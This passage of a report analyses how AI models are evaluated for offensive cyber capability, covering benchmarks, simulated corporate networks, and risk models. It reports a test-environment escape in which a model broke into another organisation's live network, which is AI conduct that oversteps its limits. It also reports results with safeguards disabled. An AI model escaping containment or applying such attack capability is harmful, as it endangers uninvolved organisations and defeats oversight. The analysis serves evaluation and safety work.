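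To choose the techniques, a security expert reviewed all 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques in ATT&CK version 15.1. The expert gave each one a priority, from "do not implement" to "strongly consider using", and rated how hard it would be to simulate. The easiest techniques could be simulated without imitating an organisation, its network traffic or its people. The hardest required simulated human behaviour and were likely to raise legal problems.

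For practical reasons, this method favours techniques that fit on a few small virtual machines, which limits what the tests measure. In the phishing challenge, for example, the target opens every link it receives, so the model never has to persuade anybody, which is the difficult part of phishing. A pass shows that the model can set up a server and read what arrives there.

Anurin and colleagues say that the challenges cover all 14 tactics, but their table lists only 13, omitting Resource Development. This may be a labelling error, because their text gives the code-signing challenge the ID of Develop Capabilities, which belongs to Resource Development, while the table puts the challenge under Defense Evasion. Another challenge has a Credential Access ID in the text but is labelled "Privilege Escalation" in the table. These errors are small, but when a tactic has only one challenge, the result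 for that tactic depends entirely on how the challenge is labelled.

Anurin and colleagues tested 14 models in 80 configurations, with at least ten attempts per combination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 59 per cent, followed by GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o solved a difficult challenge that Claude 3.5 Sonnet never solved, which required finding and exploiting a vulnerable service. On an easier challenge about behaving differently under a debugger, Claude succeeded every time and GPT-4o 43 per cent of the time. *LLM agents security duality*, a 2026 survey, instead lists GPT-4o as the best model, with a 73 per cent success rate and all 15 challenges solved. It may have used a different version of the paper, which Anurin and colleagues revised in November 2024.

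3CB found that a model's completion rate can depend on the format in which it writes its commands, even though the format has nothing to do with hacking. The agent scaffold has to separate commands from the model's commentary, and it can ask for them in XML, JSON or Markdown. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with XML than with JSON, while the rates for Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2 varied much less. A tester who tried only JSON would have seriously underestimated GPT-4o and might have blamed the low score on poor knowledge of the techniques.

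Anurin and colleagues therefore used each model's best configuration for each challenge, and counted a model as capable in principle if it succeeded even once. They reasoned that a determined attacker with more computing power would find an even better configuration. This approach is right for warning about what a model might do but, like DeepMind's solve rates, it gives little information about reliability.

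### A benchmark for a single tactic

The most informative of the newer test sets, *CyberPersistBench*, covers only Persistence, the tactic of keeping access to a compromised machine. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks stop once a model has broken in, although a restart or a changed password can easily end an intruder's access.

The benchmark has 203 tasks based on 46 families of mechanism, such as system services and login credentials. The agent starts with limited access to a compromised machine. After it finishes, the testers revoke that access, restart services or reboot the machine, depending on the task, and check whether the agent's foothold still works. They reject a foothold that damages the machine's legitimate functions. The researchers checked a human-written solution to each task by hand to confirm that the task is possible.

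Six levels of scoring show where an attempt failed, and an agent gets credit for a level only if it has passed all the earlier ones. These are the results with the same scaffold for every model, and three attempts per task:

| Model | Wrote a valid file or setting | System accepted it | It worked | Survived every disruption | Passed without damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.9% | 56.2% | 48.3% | 44.8% | 42.4% |
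| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.1% | 49.8% | 43.8% | 40.9% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.0% | 50.2% | 44.3% | 40.9% | 37.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.6% | 43.3% | 35.5% | 32.5% | 31.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.8% | 36.0% | 29.1% | 28.1% | 27.6% |

The models' success rate drops most between writing a valid file and getting the operating system to accept it. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen plenty of configuration files in training, whereas registering one requires them to deal with permissions and errors on a particular machine. The models' main difficulty was setting up a working foothold. Once they had one, it survived the disruptions in 92 to 97 per cent of cases, so survival is less of a problem than the benchmark's premise would suggest.

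With security controls such as signature checks switched on, success fell to between 5.5 and 13.3 per cent (7 to 17 of 128 tasks).

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the highest score in the study, 44.8 per cent, with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. Codex CLI's safety rules blocked all three attempts at 22 tasks, which Chen and colleagues left out of the score. Counting them as failures would give 81 out of 203, or 39.9 per cent, which is lower than the model's score with the common scaffold. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring what the model can do, but the lower figure is a better measure of what an attacker could get from the product as sold.

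### How much of ATT&CK the tests cover

ATT&CK version 20 has 706 techniques and sub-techniques. The table below compares four test sets with that total, including two that this report has not yet described. *yet another cybersec assistance eval* has about 100 short questions put to models from late 2024, usually with separate questions for Windows, Mac and Linux. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025) tests whether coding agents will carry out attacks. Its designers inspected the techniques one by one, kept those they could safely reproduce, and wrote 74 tasks, each for one pairing of a tactic and a technique.

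| Test set | Entries covered | Share of 706 entries | Share of 227 techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3CB | 14 | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| OCCULT's Windows scenario | 46 | 6.5% | At most 20.3% |
| *yet another cybersec assistance eval* | 52 | 7.4% | 15.9% |
| *Your Harness is Not Secure* | At most 74 | At most 10.5% | At most 32.6% |

These shares assume that every entry still exists in the current version, and they fall whenever MITRE adds entries. 3CB's challenges haven't changed, but its coverage of techniques has fallen from 6.9 per cent in 2024 to 6.2 per cent now.

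A test set can be useful even if it covers a small share of techniques, as opinion polls are, though they reach a far smaller share of the population. Anurin and colleagues describe 3CB as a sample of cyber skills in much the same way. But a sample has to be large enough and fairly chosen. Even if 3CB's 15 challenges were a random sample, a model that solved 9 of them might be able to handle anywhere from about 36 to 80 per cent of techniques. The choice wasn't random, because the designers preferred techniques they could simulate. Adding more techniques that are easy to simulate would narrow the range without correcting that bias.

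A test set may not need to cover the whole matrix, because attackers use some techniques far more than others. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), which labels reports of real attacks, contains only 269 techniques and sub-techniques. Phishing and encrypting a victim's data are among the most frequent. A small test set focused on common techniques could be more useful than a larger one spread evenly over the matrix.

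### What it means to cover a technique

A test set can count as covering a tactic even if it tests only one procedure. 3CB has one challenge for Persistence, in which the model installs a login key on a machine and connects with it. CyberPersistBench has 203 tasks for the same tactic, and the best models fail more than half of them. 3CB covers about fourteen times as many tactics, but it reveals much less about whether a model can keep access to a real machine.

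Difficulty also varies within a technique. ATT&CK's Hide Artifacts includes hiding files and hiding user accounts. In *yet another cybersec assistance eval*, three models answered questions about hidden files on three operating systems, five times each. All 45 answers were correct, but only one of their 45 answers about hidden accounts was. The models' scores on Hide Artifacts could therefore range from almost zero to perfect, depending on which of these questions a test includes.

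Effort differs even more between tactics. Missotten and colleagues cite a 2016 industry study that found attackers spend about 80 per cent of their time on lateral movement. The figure is old and comes from a security company, but even if the true share is half that, 3CB gives lateral movement far too little weight, with only one challenge out of 15. Guru and colleagues have similar doubts about judging human attackers by how many techniques they use.

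Knowledge tests can also overstate what a model can do. In CyberPersistBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a valid file or setting in 70 per cent of tasks but passed only 38 per cent. A written test would probably have given it credit for many of the tasks it failed despite writing a valid file or setting.

These tests can also understate what a model can do. In *yet another cybersec assistance eval*, GPT-4o scored five out of five for listing user accounts on Windows and on a Mac, but zero on Linux, where the job is just as routine. According to Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries*, the marking checks whether the expected methods appear in the answer, so a correct answer that uses another method can fail. A refusal would also fail, which may be why no model scored a point on keyloggers. An agent with a terminal might have tried a command and seen that it worked.

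A practical test may measure the scaffold more than the model. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes an experiment in a practice Windows network with 14 kinds of technique planted in it. With a specialised scaffold, all nine models completed at least 96 per cent of them. With direct prompting, coverage ranged from 21 to 54 per cent. Simple, well-known attacks often worked without the scaffold, and the largest gaps were in techniques that took several steps. The scaffolded scores give a reasonable indication of what an attacker with good software could do, but they are too close together to rank the models.

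### The designers' replies

The designers of these tests concede much of this. Anurin and colleagues write that 3CB needs to extend to many more techniques and that its sample could represent the range of cyber skills much better. They invited other researchers to add challenges until the set covered every entry. They also say that each existing challenge accurately reflects a model's ability to apply the technique it describes. That is plausible for the code-signing task but much less so for the phishing task, in which the target clicks on everything.

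OCCULT is easier to defend against the criticism that it tests only knowledge, because Kouremetis and colleagues use its multiple-choice questions to assess a model as an adviser to a human attacker. An attacker who can already type the commands and fix the errors may need only the right answer, so a score above 90 per cent is relevant to that use. It is weak evidence of whether a model could act alone. The OCCULT team planned more realistic scenarios, and told Infosecurity Magazine that they wanted to measure how well a model performs an action and how easily defenders would detect it, as well as whether it succeeds.

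Chen and colleagues chose depth over breadth, and their results suggest that this is the better use of limited resources. But their method takes a lot of work. Covering all fifteen tactics at 203 tasks each would require about 3,000 tasks, each with its own environment and a checked solution. Even that would leave out the links between tactics, because the agent in CyberPersistBench is given its first foothold. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* objects to isolated tasks in general because an attacker's options at each step of a real campaign depend on what happened in earlier steps.

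## Running a whole attack in a simulated network

In CyberPersistBench, the testers give the agent a foothold, whereas in a cyber range it usually has to gain one and then decide what to do with it. In a separate test of password theft, the next step is set by the task, but in a range the model has to choose between looking for passwords, searching for other machines and going back to try another way in. It also has to keep track of what it finds, because a server name it saw in the second hour may only become useful in the tenth. After a failed capture-the-flag challenge, the testers start the next one on a fresh machine, but a model that locks an account or crashes a service in a range has to work around the damage.

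These demands can separate models that score similarly on shorter tests. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored above 90 per cent on Irregular's short network attack challenges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran both on its hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack, and the range probably also required more original research than the short challenges did.

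### How a range is built

AISI used to adapt public capture-the-flag challenges. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that it moved to its own ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The custom ranges have several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software.

Designers typically invent an organisation and set a goal for the attacker, such as control of the whole network. They build virtual computers and fill them with accounts, files and services. In most ranges, they also plant a chain of weaknesses that leads from the starting point to the goal. They need to be able to reset and copy the range, because a single attempt can take more than a day. SpecterOps, an American security company that helped build AISI's ranges, sells dozens of ready-made scenarios, and its *Cyber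 Ranges for AI* advertises the option to run many copies at once.

Each link in a planted chain is a step, and testers score a run by the number of steps it completes. Steps are much smaller than kill chain stages, and the same ATT&CK tactic can come up many times. In the Target breach, the move from the billing system to the tills fills one row of the table, but a range modelled on that breach might divide it into a dozen steps. The finer division would be an improvement, because finding the route was probably much of the work.

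However, a step count gives easy and hard steps the same weight, so completing 16 of 32 steps may be far more or far less than half the work. The steps also follow the route the designers planned, so a model that finds a shortcut can reach the goal with a low score unless the testers adjust for it.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Its 32 steps run from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports the first complete runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

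Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The seven failed runs averaged just under 18 steps, only about two more than Opus 4.6's average. This suggests a difficult section around the middle of the range, after which a model can usually finish. But the failed runs could also have stopped at widely different points and still averaged 18 steps.

AISI gives these averages in steps rather than stages. Since the simulated attack starts with reconnaissance and ends with takeover, the middle steps presumably involve finding other machines, getting credentials and moving between systems inside the network. Most of that work falls under the kill chain's seventh stage. The earlier models' results therefore provide little evidence about the first six stages, and AISI limits its conclusion to small, vulnerable networks "where access to a network has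 been gained".

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. That is double the earlier version's success rate, but ten attempts are too few to show that the model improved. Two equally good versions would show a gap this large in more than a third of such comparisons.

The savings formula used for Gemini's solve rates also works with these success rates. At the salary in DeepMind's expert survey, 20 hours of work cost $5,000. With a success rate of 3 in 10, using the model saves money if each attempt, including any checking, costs less than $1,500. At 6 in 10, the limit is $3,000. Both limits assume that failed attempts do no harm.

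### More computing per attempt

Testers limit how many tokens the model may use in each attempt. The limit for The Last Ones was 100 million, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. An agent rereads its record of the attack before each new command, so if that record averages 80,000 tokens, the limit allows about 1,250 commands. DeepMind's early tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash allowed only 30 commands.

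*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined how such budgets affect results on The Last Ones and six other benchmarks. Five models attempted The Last Ones five times each. The testers told the models whether they had reached the final goal but gave no credit or hints along the way.

The record of a long attack eventually grows too long for a model to read at once. The agent scaffold then replaces the older part with a summary written by the model. In the study's main experiments this happened at 130,000 tokens, and the cyber tests followed a nearly identical procedure. If the model leaves a password or a server name out of its summary, it has to find that information again. A model can therefore do poorly at a late stage because of a bad summary it wrote several hours earlier, and testing that stage separately would not reveal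 this.

Models get further with larger token budgets. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens and expected it to improve with more. Its success rate of 3 out of 10 is for that budget, and a richer or more patient attacker might do better. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models make better use of large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss much of the difference between generations.

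Comparing models at different budgets causes the opposite problem. AISI ran two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, only up to 10 million tokens. Comparing their scores with Mythos Preview's score at 100 million would exaggerate the progress between them. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing results across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. Results at low budgets also show what an attacker with little money could do.

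How testers divide the budget also matters. The study found that running several short attempts in parallel helped least on tasks where the model's earlier actions change the environment. A range is one of these tasks, and each new attempt has to start from the beginning.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the sections with ordinary IT, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A run doesn't test the stages that a model never reaches. Assessing them requires either a separate exercise or a run that starts further along.

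McFadyen and colleagues confirm that the newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete both ranges. It finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

By October 2026, AI models in at least one laboratory were attacking industrial equipment much faster. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests that Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, ran in an isolated lab with physical machinery. The models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The difference from Cooling Tower could be due to better models, an easier network or a starting point that skipped the hardest part.

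### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the range on which the two OpenAI models' results differed. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on cyber defence, helped review its security. AISI did not plant a route through the range. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to see whether a model could find and exploit a way through a carefully designed network by itself.

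*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows networks for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators use a dedicated workstation. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run endpoint protection, which is software that looks for malicious activity. The model starts on an attacker's machine that can reach the network but has no account there. Its goal is to obtain the research network's chief administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password stored on the network. The testers gave it no guidance beyond this goal.

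| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem prevented a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of the range, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

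Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model can reliably break into this network. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all twelve only about one time in twenty. The results are weaker evidence about other networks, because every run used the same one.

The cost is more striking than the success rate. At the salary in DeepMind's survey, $168 buys about 40 minutes of an expert's time. If an expert would need seven hours or more to break into Zero Energy, the saving is at least tenfold, the reduction that Google's *Gemini 2.5* report treated as critical. An expert seems very likely to need that long for a hardened network with no known way in, though an attack on a real company would have other costs that the range doesn't include.

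Larger budgets can't explain this result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI had allowed for the much easier Last Ones. The models used their tokens differently. AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. In kill chain terms, a model that builds a tool during an intrusion has returned to weaponization, which DeepMind's experts considered the most expensive stage.

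An unintended fault in the range's router also helped the models. It let them make connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Real networks have plenty of configuration errors too, but this one made the range a less severe test of initial access than its designers had intended. The result is therefore better evidence about the later work inside the network than about initial access.

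Without a planned route, there are no steps to count in advance, so GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate of zero doesn't show how far it got. It could have failed at the first machine or just short of the goal. The Last Ones is less realistic, but its step counts showed Opus 4.6 getting closer to the end before any model finished.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduces the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks models by their ability to find software flaws and to attack a Windows network. The firm scores models by stage and doesn't count the steps of a planned route. It first tested 18 American and Chinese models, and judged their progress from the network's records, including traffic, logs from individual machines and an intrusion detection system. This is a good method because it doesn't rely on a model's own report of what it achieved.

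Booz Allen calls its seven stages a kill chain, but they differ a good deal from Lockheed Martin's. The second column below compares Booz Allen's stages with the 2011 definitions, and the third compares them with ATT&CK version 20.

| Booz Allen's stage | Nearest kill chain stage | Nearest ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Initial access | Delivery, exploitation | Initial Access |
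| Foothold | Installation | Persistence |
| Credential access | Actions on objectives | Credential Access |
| Privilege escalation | Actions on objectives | Privilege Escalation |
| Lateral movement | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement |
| Objective (control of the Windows domain) | Actions on objectives | Credential Access, for one of the two goals named |

Booz Allen took most of its stage names from ATT&CK and put them in a fixed order. This suits a range, since four of the stages divide the part of the attack that Lockheed Martin's model lumps together. The seventh and last stage is a little odd, because ATT&CK places one of its two goals under the tactic that corresponds to the fourth stage. That goal is DCSync, a way of obtaining password data from the network's central login server. ATT&CK lists DCSync as a sub-technique of OS Credential Dumping.

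Of the 18 models, four reached full control of the domain, four got as far as lateral movement, and two got through credential access. All but one broke into the network, which leaves seven that got in but apparently did not get as far as credential access. By mid-2026, almost every leading model could break into this network, and the strong ones differed from the rest in how far they got afterward. AISI's results on The Last Ones fit this pattern.

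Booz Allen also states that only one of the 18 models could carry out the full attack, which seems to conflict with the four that gained control of the domain. The starting conditions may explain the difference. Booz Allen tested the models both with and without login credentials, and a model that reaches the last stage only after receiving credentials has skipped part of the attack. Testing both ways is sensible because it helps separate trouble breaking into the network from trouble moving through it. But "four of 18" and "one of 18" give readers quite different ideas of how common the capability was.

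The overall index averages two scores:

index = (vulnerability research score + kill chain attainment score) / 2.

The first score comes from searching software for flaws without access to its source code. An easy test has planted flaws in a small section of code, while a hard one requires the model to find zero-days in a much larger section. The second score depends on how far the model gets through the seven stages. Claude Mythos came first in the original ranking with 74 and 86, which average to an index of 80. The separate scores are more useful than the average, because a model with scores of 100 and 60 would have the same index but be much better at supplying exploits to others and much worse at running an attack.

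Booz Allen sells cyber services, and its report urges the United States to speed up its work on AI for both attack and defence, so the firm has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its logs are a reasonable safeguard against exaggerating how far each model got, but not against choosing a network that was easy to attack. The firm has since tested newer models, and an addendum to the report revises the original rankings.

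### What ranges leave out

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse for the Zero Energy tests, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. The distinction matters less for models that anyone can download. Moonshot has released its Kimi K3 model this way, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations during testing.

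The lack of active defenders is probably the most serious omission. The Last Ones had none, and setting off alerts did not count against a model. Zero Energy had automatic endpoint protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. In a company with a good security team, somebody would often notice an intruder within 15 hours and disconnect the machine. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only about half its attempts at Irregular's evasion challenges, so it might have done much worse against such a team. However, nobody at Target acted on the alarms its software raised, so a range without responders is a fair model of some companies, though not of the best-defended ones.

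Security settings can also determine how far an attack goes. *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation in which a model took over a deliberately exposed machine and extracted credentials, but repeatedly failed to move to other machines. The network used microsegmentation, which restricts the connections each machine can make. This account comes from Zero Networks, a security company with an interest in the result, but it illustrates how one defence can stop a model that has completed the earlier stages of an attack.

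Zero Energy lacked some protections that a careful company would have. Zorz reports that AISI had turned off a group of Windows features because they didn't work well in the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, protects login credentials in a machine's memory. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Both choices probably made the attack easier, and turning off the Windows features probably helped with Credential Access in particular.

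Other omissions could make a range easier or harder than a real network. Zero Energy had no real users, so a model couldn't trick anybody into giving up a password, but no employee could notice something strange and report it either. It also had no old systems or forgotten accounts, which often help attackers. Everything ran on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services to manage logins and security. Real companies are larger and messier, and it isn't obvious whether a model that solved Zero Energy would find them harder.

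Most of these ranges also end before the attacker has done any damage. The Last Ones ends when the model takes over the network, Booz Allen's seventh stage is control of the domain, and the goal of Zero Energy would count in ATT&CK as Credential Access. None of the three requires the model to find the valuable files, steal them unnoticed or extort money from the victim. An attacker with full control of a network is well placed to do these things, but some of the remaining work, such as laundering a ransom, has little to do with hacking.

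Real attackers also risk losing their access, exposing their methods or going to prison, so they may avoid actions that a model in a range will try. Containment can fail, too. According to Booz Allen, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network in a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It noted that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve on these results. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be more useful to a skilled intruder than its record on Zero Energy suggests.

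## Combining stage results into an estimate of risk

Even a cyber range tests a model on only one invented network. To estimate how much more dangerous AI makes cyberattacks in general, evaluators need to combine results from separate stages or tactics. They can multiply success rates, look for the steps that hold attackers back, or build a risk model that also estimates how many attackers there are and how much damage they do. The choice of method can determine whether the same test results look alarming or unimportant.

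### Multiplying success rates

The simplest method treats an attack as n steps that must all succeed. If the outcome of each step doesn't depend on the others, the chance of completing the attack is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

A model that gets through each of the kill chain's seven stages 90 per cent of the time completes 48 per cent of its attacks. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has 32 steps, and a model that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time would finish it 19 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score well on separate exercises and still usually fail at a long attack.

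The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the success rate per step from the success rate for the whole attack. Finishing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, as the first version of Claude Mythos Preview did, implies a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step. Finishing in 6 of 10 implies 98.4 per cent. A test of a single step would need several hundred attempts with each model to detect this difference reliably, yet over all 32 steps it doubles the success rate. Progress on whole attacks can therefore seem sudden even if models have been improving steadily at each step.

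The estimate depends on how an analyst divides the attack into stages. Multiplying a 90 per cent success rate across seven stages gives 48 per cent for the whole attack. Splitting each stage in two and assuming 90 per cent for every half lowers the estimate to 23 per cent, although the attack is the same. A success rate measured on one set of tasks therefore can't simply be applied to a stage in a different scheme.

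The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because attackers can often try again. A model that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time completes 19 per cent of 32-step attacks if it gets one attempt per step. If the same model gets a second attempt at every step, its success rate per step rises to 99.75 per cent and it completes 92 per cent of attacks. If half of all first failures alert a defender who ends the attack, the same model completes only 43 per cent, even with second attempts after the other failures.

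Failures can also share a cause. Suppose a model always succeeds at each of seven stages on half of all networks, and succeeds 80 per cent of the time per stage on the other half, which are better defended. Its average per stage is 90 per cent, which would imply that it completes 48 per cent of its attacks if the stages were independent. It actually completes about 60 per cent, because the failures are concentrated on the same networks. Dependence can also lower the completion rate, as when an exploit succeeds but is noisy enough to make every later stage harder.

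Some evidence suggests that the steps in The Last Ones differ in difficulty or depend on one another. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model with that success rate would complete about 12 steps on average in its failed runs. Mythos Preview averaged just under 18, though seven failed runs are too few to rule out chance.

Human help changes the result even more. A model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time at six stages and 10 per cent of the time at the seventh would complete about 9 per cent of attacks alone. If a person who succeeds 90 per cent of the time took over the seventh stage, the pair would complete about 85 per cent. Multiplying a model's success rates estimates what it can do unaided, but can badly underestimate how much it helps someone who has the one skill it lacks.

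A low success rate is also less reassuring if the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. If the chance of success is 19 per cent per company, an attacker who tries ten similar companies has an 88 per cent chance of breaking into at least one, assuming the outcomes are independent. To estimate the number of successful attacks from a success rate, an analyst has to know how many attempts attackers make and what stops them from making more.

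### Steps that limit the number of attacks

Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* starts from that second problem. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, something must be preventing them from carrying out 2,000. One possibility is a rate-limiting step, which gets much harder the more often attackers do it. For example, ransomware groups may run out of easy victims. The other is what the Institute calls a thermostatic effect, a reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as police action or greater caution among potential victims.

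The Institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase attacks if three conditions hold:

- It helps with every rate-limiting step.
- No important thermostatic effect is holding attacks down.
- The same advance doesn't help defenders to the same degree.

Every rate-limiting step matters. For example, a gang might be able to find 100 suitable companies a month, break into 20, take over the networks of 5 and launder the proceeds from 4. If AI let it break into ten times as many companies, it would still complete only four attacks a month. Taking over ten times as many networks wouldn't help either, unless the gang could also launder more money.

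In the cost-share formula, by contrast, making any stage cheaper reduces the cost of the whole attack. Which approach is better depends on whether attackers can spend the savings on other stages. The cost formula is a reasonable guide if the gang can use the money it saves on break-ins to hire another money launderer, but the limiting step matters much more if it can't find one it trusts.

The Institute's analysis of phishing shows that removing bottlenecks may not lead to more attacks. The Institute judges that AI agents could remove the bottlenecks in targeted scams that get money or passwords directly from a person, whether the scammer pursues a few valuable victims or many ordinary ones. But it expects clear growth only in the scams that target many people, because AI doesn't increase the supply of valuable victims. It also expects more denial-of-service attacks that imitate real users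 of a particular website, because AI can generate such traffic. It expects little growth in attacks that simply flood a network, because they depend on a supply of easily compromised machines and profitable, unprotected targets.

This approach includes steps that technical tests usually leave out, especially turning stolen access into money. The Golden Gate Institute criticizes DeepMind's cost study for leaving out such steps, though it considers the study far more comprehensive and detailed than its own work. It also says the study doesn't consider the balance between attackers and defenders or predict which kinds of attack will increase.

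The Institute's own forecasts have two serious weaknesses. They rely on judging whether each step is a bottleneck, without estimating how many attacks it prevents, and some soon became outdated. The Institute thought that agents with special training could partly automate lateral movement and privilege escalation, but that full automation would require "very advanced AI", which it defined as AI as capable as a typical human expert at most commonplace tasks. General-purpose models have since taken over AISI's simulated networks without human guidance. Either full automation requires less capable AI than the Institute thought, or some current models already meet its definition of very advanced AI.

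The condition about defenders is probably the hardest to assess. A model that finds flaws for criminals can also find them for software companies, but a flaw stops being useful to attackers only after victims install the patch. The result depends on how quickly each side acts, which tests of attack stages don't measure. Thermostatic effects can also be slow. The Institute expects more prosecutions only if attacks get much worse, so attacks could rise sharply for some time before the reaction had much effect.

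### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on managing AI risks, led the most detailed published attempt to put numbers on these factors. Murray and colleagues estimate the expected damage from a type of attack as

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

Unlike Anthropic's ARiES score, the study multiplies its factors, because there is no harm if any of them is zero. Its nine scenarios range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a leading state conducting espionage. For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the harm without useful AI and then asked how AI would change each factor.

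The model uses ATT&CK tactics to calculate an attack's probability of success. It includes a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the attack. It assigns each tactic a single probability, which covers every use of that tactic in the attack and assumes that the preceding tactic in the list succeeded. This is better than multiplying results from unrelated tests because it allows for some dependence between tactics. Where an attacker can try either of two techniques, the model combines their probabilities as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), provided that their outcomes are independent.

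In the best-documented scenario, a group of about ten attackers gets into a small company of 75 to 250 employees through a known software flaw, then steals and encrypts its data for ransom. Murray and colleagues set Reconnaissance and Resource Development at 100 per cent because an attack wouldn't start without them. They leave out Persistence because a fast attack may not need it, and they leave out Defense Evasion and Credential Access to avoid counting the same difficulty twice.

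The table gives their most likely values for the remaining tactics. The last row gives the product of each column, but the study includes only the first product.

| Tactic | Without useful AI | With AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
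| Impact (encryption) | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Discovery | 85% | Not re-estimated | Not re-estimated |
| Collection | 90% | Not re-estimated | Not re-estimated |
| Command and Control | 90% | Not re-estimated | Not re-estimated |
| Exfiltration | 85% | Not re-estimated | Not re-estimated |
| Whole attack | 6.4% | About 10% | About 13% |

No tactic improves by more than 11 percentage points with the AI of October 2025, but together the changes raise the overall chance of success by more than half.

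The study assumes that without AI, 10 groups each make 200 attempts per year, and each successful attack causes about $0.8 million in damage, mostly the victim's recovery costs. With a success rate of 0.064, the expected harm is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The estimates with AI have slightly more groups, more attempts and more damage, as well as a higher success rate. Multiplying the most likely values for the AI of October 2025 gives about $246 million a year, or 2.4 times as much.

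The study's headline figures for the same AI are harder to compare. Murray and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from the range for each factor 100,000 times. The most likely total was $103 million. The $246 million figure is the fairer comparison with the $102 million baseline, because the baseline is the product of the most likely factors. In a lopsided distribution, the most likely total can be far below that product, so the $103 million total doesn't show that AI made no difference.

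### How uncertain the estimates are

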